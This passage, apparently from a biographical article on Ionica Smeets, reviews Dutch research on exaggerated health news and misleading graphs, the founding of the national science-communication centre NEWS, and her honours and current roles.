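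For *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018) collected 129 press releases about health research that Dutch universities and medical centres issued in 2015, along with the scientific articles behind them and the 185 news items that followed. Two coders placed the main claim of each text on a scale, with "wine is linked to cancer" near the bottom, "wine can cause cancer" higher, and "wine causes cancer" at the top. A press release or news item counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the scientific article's.

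| Press release | News items that exaggerated | Releases that led to any news |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 34 of 37 (92%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Not exaggerated | 6 of 105 (6%) | 42 of 85 (49%) |

The first column of figures supports Smeets's warning to universities. Journalists rarely exaggerated when the press release did not. The design can't prove that the release was the cause, since a journalist might have worked from the article or another news item. But the coders often saw sentences that journalists had copied word for word. Smeets wrote a column for one of the newspapers in the sample and took no part in collecting, coding or analysing the data.

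The second column complicates what Smeets said in 2016. The Cardiff researchers had found that sober press releases got into the news just as often as exaggerated ones, and she reported this as good news, while cautioning that it was only a correlation. In the Netherlands, the exaggerated ones got into the news more often. That difference is based on 21 exaggerated releases and is barely statistically significant, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, press officers who follow her advice may get less coverage, and an appeal to accuracy alone may not be enough to persuade them.

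Checking whether an article quotes an outside expert might help readers protect themselves from exaggeration. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) combined the Dutch material with Cardiff's 462 press releases and 668 news articles from 2011. Only about 7 per cent of the articles in either country contained a new quotation from an independent expert. The odds of exaggeration were 2.6 times as high in the articles without one.

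A journalist with time to call an expert probably also has time to read the research, so the call itself may not reduce exaggeration. An expert quotation also isn't a very useful check for readers, because nearly all articles lack one and most of those don't exaggerate.

More recently, the group made the same kind of comparison in astrobiology, where some speculation is unavoidable. Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere*, examined three decades of academic papers, press releases and news articles. Speculation was more frequent in the press releases and news articles than in the papers, and especially common in news about planets around other stars. Promises that scientists would soon detect life were rare. Scientists can speculate openly and honestly, so speculation is not the same as exaggeration. But as in the health studies,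 universities' own press releases already differed from the papers they announced.

### Misleading graphs

A bar chart of average heights whose axis starts at 1.50 metres can make a Dutch person look more than three times as tall as an Indonesian. Experts worry a great deal about such cut-off axes, and *Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they should. It used line graphs showing the rising numbers of an invented bird, the Bluebeak, in Denmark. Half of the stories shown with the graphs called the bird endangered, and the other half called it a threat to the ecosystem. Each of the 247 American participants saw one story, with either a full or a cut-off axis.

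People's opinion of the rise depended mostly on the story. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), those who read about an endangered bird rated it 1.86 points higher. The cut-off axis added only a quarter of a point. It also raised people's estimates of the increase, which was actually about 16 per cent, by 9 percentage points. Both effects of the axis lost statistical significance once the team added graph literacy, the score on a short test of reading graphs, to its model. The team concluded that graphs mislead people less than expected, although people with low graph literacy have trouble with the estimates.

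The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. The team assigned the graphs at random, so the simple comparison was already fair, and an error of 9 points on 16 is large. In the bigger model, the figure for the axis applies to somebody who scores zero on the test, and it is very uncertain, ranging from 7 points lower to 18 points higher. That model also showed no clear difference between good and poor graph readers. The team had also excluded 41 people with extreme estimates, who may have been the most confused.

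So a cut-off axis probably distorts how big a change looks but has little effect on people's opinion of it. This complicates the alarm about misleading graphs and is a fair example of why Smeets wants experts to test their worries.

She, Willems, Peter Burger of the fact-checking project Nieuwscheckers and the postdoc Winnifred Wijnker also tested ways to correct the impression such graphs give. In January 2022 they showed 441 Americans bar charts with cut-off axes and asked how big the difference between the bars was, from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). Each person then saw one of four kinds of correction. On average the corrections lowered the ratings by 12 points, and half of that effect remained a week later.

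In her 2023 lecture Smeets reported that showing an accurate chart next to the misleading one worked best. It did at first, but after a week the four corrections worked equally well. People also fell somewhat less for new misleading charts. They rated the differences in accurate charts lower too, so they may simply have become more cautious about all graphs. Nieuwscheckers now uses these corrections in a section called Chart Police.

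All of this came from paid American survey-takers with more education than average. For *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) therefore turned to Dutch vocational students, whom researchers seldom study. The team began in six classrooms, but many students clicked through the questionnaire without much attention, so it did not use those answers. It kept ten interviews in which students thought aloud, and then surveyed 130 current or recent students online.

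In the interviews, many students noticed that an axis didn't start at zero but didn't see it as a problem. After seeing corrections, almost all of them spotted the trick in new bar charts, often with a feeling of triumph. Their own experience also affected their answers. One student called a difference between the numbers of cats and dogs small because people can get more cats than dogs.

In the survey, corrections lowered the ratings by 10 points, and a plain black-and-white correction worked as well as a colourful one. Before the corrections, students rated the differences in misleading graphs 8.4 points higher than in accurate ones. When they rated new graphs afterwards, the gap was 6.0 points. This improvement is small, and some of it may be due to the change in topics rather than to learning. Three-dimensional pie charts, which designers often warn against, hardly misled the students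 in the first place.

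## The national centre, honours and present roles

In May 2022 Robbert Dijkgraaf, the Dutch minister of education, culture and science, announced a national centre for science communication and set aside 10 million euros for it. He asked Smeets and Alex Verkade to work out what the centre should be. Verkade was head of external relations at SIA, the part of the Dutch Research Council that funds practice-oriented research. Both had argued for such a centre for years, according to Leiden University's *Ionica Smeets and Alex Verkade coordinators of national centre for science communication* (2022).

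They had six months, starting in October 2022. Shortly before they began, in Cursor's *Ionica Smeets is building a new centre for science communication ‘from scratch’*, Smeets explained what she hoped to change. She said that many projects try to reach as many people as possible but end up reaching a few fellow researchers, and that scientists who do communicate well tend to work alone and have to figure everything out for themselves.

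### The action plan

Verkade and Smeets (2023) gave Dijkgraaf their action plan, *Nationaal Expertisecentrum Wetenschap & Samenleving* ("National Centre of Expertise on Science and Society", or NEWS), on 12 April 2023. Their main complaint was that people in the field don't learn from earlier projects. Most activities are one-off projects that depend on a few enthusiasts. When the money runs out, the people and their tools disappear, and the next project starts from nothing.

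Universities often confuse science communication with PR or student recruitment, and treat researchers who do it as hobbyists. One person told Verkade and Smeets that nobody hires an expert for something they do for fun. As a result, few people set a goal or check whether they have reached it. Most activities present results, but explain little about how research works and give the public little chance to respond. They also tend to miss people with less education or no scientists in their network, many of whom would like to be involved.

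When Dijkgraaf announced the centre, he gave his worry about falling trust in science as one reason for it. Verkade and Smeets found no evidence that trust was falling. The 2021 trust score of 7.4, which Smeets had also cited in her anniversary lecture, was the highest since measurements began in 2012. They warned that trust could still decline if scientists ignored the public for long enough, and that communication cannot make up for fraud or conflicts of interest.

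Verkade and Smeets based the plan on conversations with more than 400 people, dozens of reports, advice from centres abroad, and a survey and focus groups of citizens. They also looked for opponents. Of the members of parliament they invited, only Ralf Dekker of the radical-right party Forum voor Democratie accepted. They talked to the two people whose criticism of the centre had attracted the most support on social media. These critics feared that politics would mix with science, and Verkade and Smeets found that they shared many of these worries.

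Verkade and Smeets admitted that the people they spoke to were mostly white and university-educated, and that university staff were heavily overrepresented. Many also worked in the field the centre would help, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the country needed a centre. The plan also claimed that science communication wastes money, but Verkade and Smeets could not find out how much the Netherlands spends on it. The diagnosis is plausible and fits what Smeets had seen for years, but nobody had measured the size of the problem.

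NEWS was to help people who communicate science, study it or make policy about it. It would give advice, preserve what temporary projects had learned, and press universities and funders to take the work seriously. If somebody asked how to organise an evening of dialogue about sustainable energy in a community centre, for example, NEWS could bring that person together with an expert on dialogue, the organiser of a science café and a sustainability researcher, pay their costs and publish what they found.

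Verkade and Smeets preferred such conversations to an online database, partly because keeping one up to date would take more than a full-time job. They also thought that talking to people would reveal their underlying question. Smeets, for example, kept getting emails from researchers who thought nobody at their institute could do science communication, and she would reply that she knew somebody there who could.

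The centre would not organise activities for the public, fund projects, run training courses or do research, because other organisations already did all of this. It would have a staff of five or six. The plan was modest partly because an earlier national body, Stichting WeTeN, had failed. Verkade and Smeets had read WeTeN's 2003 evaluation, which compared it to Sisyphus, and concluded that its task had been impossibly broad.

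They also left "science communication" out of the name because many Dutch people associate the term with PR and one-way explanation. Independent journalists who don't see themselves as science communicators were not part of the centre's main audience, because science is not responsible for them. But the plan was for NEWS to involve them and argue for healthy funding of their work.

### An existing organisation or a foundation?

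The ministry had asked the two to place the centre inside an existing organisation. In January 2023 they decided to advise against this and propose an independent foundation instead.

They argued mainly that NEWS must be able to criticise anyone in the field without worrying about the interests of a parent organisation. If it belonged to one university, for instance, the others might see it as a competitor's project. The German and Swedish centres had advised them to choose a foundation. None of the people they consulted could point to an obvious host either. Every candidate had drawbacks, such as conflicting interests or reluctant managers.

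Dijkgraaf accepted the advice on the day he received it. In his letter to parliament, *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2023), he agreed that independence mattered but warned that being too detached from the field would put the centre's influence and future at risk. A host would have given NEWS partners and a home from the start. Setting up a foundation also took longer, since the finance ministry and the Court of Audit had to look at the proposal first.

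The plan included a steering group of twenty to thirty people from universities, museums, funders and elsewhere to address the worry about detachment. The Dutch Research Council would provide an office in Utrecht but have no say over the work. Board members would serve in a personal capacity.

Funding was a harder problem, because the ministry would be the only funder and NEWS was also supposed to be independent of it. Dijkgraaf presented the arrangement as a safeguard, since no university or museum could then buy influence. Verkade and Smeets called independence their greatest worry and wondered whether a director could oppose the ministry in public. The ministry's justification for the foundation, *Onderbouwing keuze stichting Nationaal Expertisecentrum Wetenschap en Samenleving*, describes the subsidy as the ministry's main means of control. It also says that NEWS should seek other income,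 including donations, so that it can survive after 2031, but the donors may be organisations it is meant to criticise.

Parliament had to be given a chance to respond before the foundation could be set up. The written questions and answers are in *Voornemen tot oprichting Nationaal Expertisecentrum Wetenschap en Samenleving* (2024), a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour party, supported the centre but asked how it could encourage a two-way exchange if it neither worked with citizens nor did research on them. Dijkgraaf answered that NEWS would use panel surveys and its steering group to find out what people thought and pass this on to the institutions.

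The liberal party D66 asked how the foundation would protect its independence. The minister replied that its statutes barred civil servants from the board. The statutes also gave him hardly any powers beyond the right to advance notice of changes to them or of a decision to dissolve the foundation.

BBB, a party with roots in farmers' protests, found the centre's purpose vague and asked why a caretaker cabinet was setting up a subsidised foundation instead of leaving the decision to its successor. Dijkgraaf pointed out that he had announced the centre and its budget in 2022, before the cabinet fell, so he was only carrying out existing policy.

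That settles the point about timing better than the one about usefulness. On usefulness, he mostly repeated the action plan and pointed to the British centre on which NEWS was modelled. The successes he credited to that centre were an award for institutions that support public engagement and a tool they can use to assess themselves. Institutions may find both useful, but neither proves that the public is better off.

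He sent his answers on 1 February 2024. Because the three parties together held more than a fifth of the seats, the law required waiting a further fourteen days. Smeets co-founded the foundation later that year.

### What citizens want

In 2025 researchers from NEWS and Smeets's department in Leiden published a study in the journal JCOM of how Dutch citizens see science communication. They had gathered the material through an online survey and focus groups before NEWS existed, according to Leiden University's *Dutch people are interested in science, but want to be more involved*. The design matches that of the research for the action plan, which surveyed a representative sample of 376 adults. Its focus groups included visitors to a science café in Deventer, diners at a community kitchen in The Hague, and pupils at two secondary schools.

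In the survey, 63 per cent said they were interested in science. About a quarter saw a lack of knowledge as an obstacle, and roughly as many saw no obstacle at all. The 63 per cent may be an overestimate because, according to the action plan, respondents were first told that science is about asking questions and being curious, and is therefore everywhere.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the sample scored 3.6 for interest in science, while adults at a family science day in Leiden had scored 4.5. The sample also talked about science less often, scoring 3.1 against 4.0. This supports the complaint that science events mainly attract people who are already interested in science.

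The most striking result is about who should decide what scientists study. The Rathenau Institute, which studies the role of science in society, had asked a similar question in 2015.

| Attitude to choosing research topics | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| I don't need a say | 58% | about 37% |
| The public should have a say, but I needn't take part | 27% | just over 40% |
| I would like a say myself | 13% | 21% |
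| I already have one | 2% | about 2% |

With 376 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the drop from 58 to 37 percent. The wording may explain some of it. In 2015 people could say that they didn't need a say as long as scientists did their work well. The action plan gives the 2023 option without that condition, which makes it sound more indifferent. The share of people who take part didn't change, and saying yes in a survey takes much less effort than spending an evening taking part.

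The plan emphasised dialogue, but many people in the focus groups thought of science communication as television or lessons and were happy just to listen. When some colleagues suggested that these people didn't know what they really wanted, Smeets objected that it would be patronising to force a dialogue on them. An invitation to take part may not be enough for people like the visitor to the community kitchen who wanted nothing to do with science because, in their view, nobody took citizens seriously anyway.

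Under its plan, NEWS was to be modest and let others in the field be the public face of any message, which makes much of its work hard to see from outside. For example, the University of Twente (2025) announced that NEWS would visit on 22 April 2025 to discuss with at most 25 people how the university and its researchers could shape their relationship with society. Dijkgraaf promised parliament independent evaluations in 2028 and 2031, in which the evaluators will have to judge whether such conversations change what universities do.

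### A medal with the wrong name

In 2022 Smeets held the Nature Marsilius visiting professorship at Heidelberg University. In 2023 she won the Iris Medal, a 10,000-euro prize for excellent science communication. Three Dutch science museums founded the prize in 2019 for people, projects and institutions that have reached a wide audience in an original way for at least five years. Dijkgraaf had won it before her.

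Irispenning's *Juryrapport* (2023) opens with a piece of mathematics from one of Smeets's photo comics. The problem is to choose the best candidate when you see them one at a time, in random order, and can't go back to one you have rejected. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent (the total divided by e, or 2.718…) and then choose the first candidate who is better than everyone before. With many candidates, this finds the best one about 37 per cent of the time. The jury didn't need the method because its favourite was already at the top of the list.

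It praised her long record, her humour and her habit of looking for people to work with. It cited the newspaper column, the television programmes, *Rekenen voor je leven* and her cartoon double Pionica, who chairs Duckburg's algebra society. It also quoted the personal reason she gave in her inaugural lecture for choosing science communication over mathematics: some children would be very happy studying science but grow up where nobody tells them they can, and a single talk or article may make the difference.

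Smeets had criticised the medal for being named after Iris, the Greek goddess who carried messages from the gods to humans. She thinks too many academics and policymakers see science communication that way. The jury said it had taken note of her criticism.

The jury also disclosed that she was on the supervisory board of Rijksmuseum Boerhaave, one of the three museums behind the prize, and remarked that the world of Dutch science communication is small. The museum's director, whom that board supervises, was one of the six jurors, and the jury didn't say whether he had stood aside. Her record makes her an unsurprising winner, but the prize would carry more weight if he had stood aside.

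Smeets planned to spend the prize money on her master's students, she said in Leiden University's *Ionica Smeets to give Iris Medal prize money to students*. In the last three weeks of the programme, they make a product, prototype or pilot for a faculty, company or other organisation, such as new booklets for a mathematical walk through Leiden. She thought a few hundred euros would help each project a lot. She also said that every research group should have somebody who does science communication. In her own group's annual reviews, a researcher might agree to spend 10 per cent of their time on it.

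The Open University, a distance-learning university, chose Smeets for an honorary doctorate in 2024 for making science accessible to the general public. It planned the ceremony for its fortieth anniversary celebration on 26 September. Leiden University's *Ionica Smeets receives honorary doctorate from Open University* quotes the Open University's rector, Theo Bastiaens, who said that this work fitted his university's core values and that her research helped to improve science communication. The university also gave an honorary doctorate that year to the comedian Arjen Lubach, on whose talk show Smeets had heard the public announcement of her Iris Medal.

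### Present roles

Smeets remains professor of science communication in Leiden, where she heads the Science Communication and Society group. She also helps oversee the Boerhaave museum as a member of its board.

She also chairs NEWS, which puts her in a delicate position. Board members serve in a personal capacity, but her employer is one of the universities that NEWS may need to criticise, and her department does research with NEWS. She is a good choice for chair because she knows the field better than almost anyone, but the independence she and Verkade argued for depends partly on how she handles her two jobs.
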